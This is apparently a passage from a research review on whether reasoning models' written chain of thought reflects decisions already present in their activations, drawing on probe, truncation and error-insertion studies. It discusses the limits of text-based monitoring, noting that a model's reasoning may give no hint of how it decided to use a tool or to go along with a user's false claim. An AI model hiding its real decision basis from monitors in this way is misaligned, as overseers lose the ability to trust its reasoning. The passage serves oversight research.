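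On MMLU, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the other model could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers measured how differently the two accuracies rose, where 0 means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its written reasoning still lagged behind its activations on the harder questions.

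These averages hide large differences between questions. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer from beginning to end. In one of these responses, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through the options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about Python, the probe first favored an answer that would be right for an older version of the language. Its prediction changed when the model wrote about the difference between versions in its reasoning.

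In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B by reading words directly from its activations. For questions that the model went on to answer correctly, they counted how often the correct answer was the top word read from the activations somewhere in the prompt, before any reasoning. The ranges below come from two ways of reading the activations.

| Type of question | Answer readable before the reasoning |
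|---|---|
| One fact | 89–92% |
| Two chained facts | 39–43% |
| Several steps of deduction or tracking | 53–63% |
| Arranging objects from clues | 5–7% |

A plausible wrong answer was the top word in at most 5% of cases, except in the arrangement puzzles, where it came up more often than the right one. Zahedi and colleagues didn't test whether the model used these early answers. In a separate experiment on two-hop questions, they found the intermediate fact was readable at two tokens but the model used it at only one, so the early answers might also go unused.

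Accuracy gains from written reasoning follow the same pattern. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that on MMLU, written reasoning helped only with the mathematical questions. Models could answer the other questions about as well without writing, so their early answers to those questions are unsurprising.

### Reasoning that the answer needs

Researchers can study cases where written reasoning is necessary by discarding questions that a model solves without it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this with difficult math, science and logic problems in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer. In GPT-OSS 20B, most of the increase in confidence usually came from one sentence. On math problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times as big as the next largest.

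The text before this jump affected the answer more than the text after it. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, GPT-OSS kept its answer in only 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered the numbers after the jump. The later text often contained doubts and checks that made no difference to the answer, but altering half of its numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs.

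Even on problems that need writing, models produce some of the text after they have decided on an answer. That share depends more on the model than on the problem's difficulty. Gemma 4 typically reached its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. Difficulty helps to explain whether a model needs to write at all, but some models keep writing for longer after they have the answer.

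Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used a similar filter. They kept math problems that a model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning, then removed as many reasoning steps as they could while the model still reached the right answer. On average, their best method kept 18% to 31% of the steps before the answer.

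A probe could tell necessary steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, before the model had written the steps that would use them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had only the text, was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy could mean that the model represents which steps it will use later, which would be a form of planning. The probe could also succeed without any plan to detect, by picking up whether a step produces a new result or repeats an old one, since steps with new results are more likely to be needed.

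Inserting an error tests how strongly the written reasoning constrains the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut off the rest and had Gemma 2 9B continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school math problems), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The kind of error doesn't explain the difference. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the error led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K.

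The low rate on GSM8K shows that one bad step seldom misleads the model. It doesn't show that the model could solve the problems without writing out its reasoning, because the model kept writing after the error and could have redone the calculation in the text. Jia and Mu therefore go too far when they conclude that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks.

Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often the model answers correctly, which depends on what the model knows as well as on how many steps it needs. Only the number of dependent steps is relevant to what fits into one forward pass. Within MMLU, errors spread most often in a subject called global facts, at 53.7%. Those questions mostly test recall, so the model probably accepted the errors because it was unsure, not because it needed the text for a long calculation.

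They also argue that monitoring fails on easy tasks because the text carries no information, and on hard tasks because errors spread before anyone can intervene. But when an error in the text determines the answer, a monitor that reads the text can detect it, even if it can't prevent it, so monitoring works best in those cases.

### An early decision is not an early search

A model that settles on an answer before it writes hasn't necessarily compared alternatives. It may have learned to call a tool whenever one seems suitable. The early choices in these studies mostly require one judgment: whether a tool fits, whether an event is out of place in its period, or which option matches a known fact. A model can make such a judgment in one pass without search. None of the experiments tested whether the model compared alternatives, and a probe trained only to predict the chosen answer couldn't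 have shown whether it did.

Researchers found the least sign of an early answer in the tasks that most resemble search. To put several objects in order from a list of clues, a solver usually has to try arrangements and reject those that break a rule. In such puzzles, Zahedi and colleagues could rarely read the answer before the model wrote its reasoning. Cox and colleagues got their weakest results on logical deduction, and Han and colleagues could predict the final answer no better than chance just before the model named a wrong candidate. All three studies used puzzles from the same collection and models with at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models might solve more of the puzzle in their activations.

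Some reasoning models try out several answers in the text they write. In many of the math solutions that Scalena and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS 20B became confident in one answer and later replaced it with another. These solutions were more than twice as long as those in which it went directly to its final answer. When the model solved the same problem again, it considered many of the same wrong answers. It may have already formed a shortlist in its activations, but some mistakes are easy enough to make that they could recur without one.

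Early decisions can matter for safety even if no search produced them. Deciding whether to use a tool, or whether to go along with a user's false claim, takes a single choice, and the model's written reasoning may give no hint of how it made that choice. Boppana and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring activations as well as text. However, their probes distinguish among four known options, and the probes for tool use distinguish between two. Such probes can reveal an early decision only if someone already knows which decision to look for.
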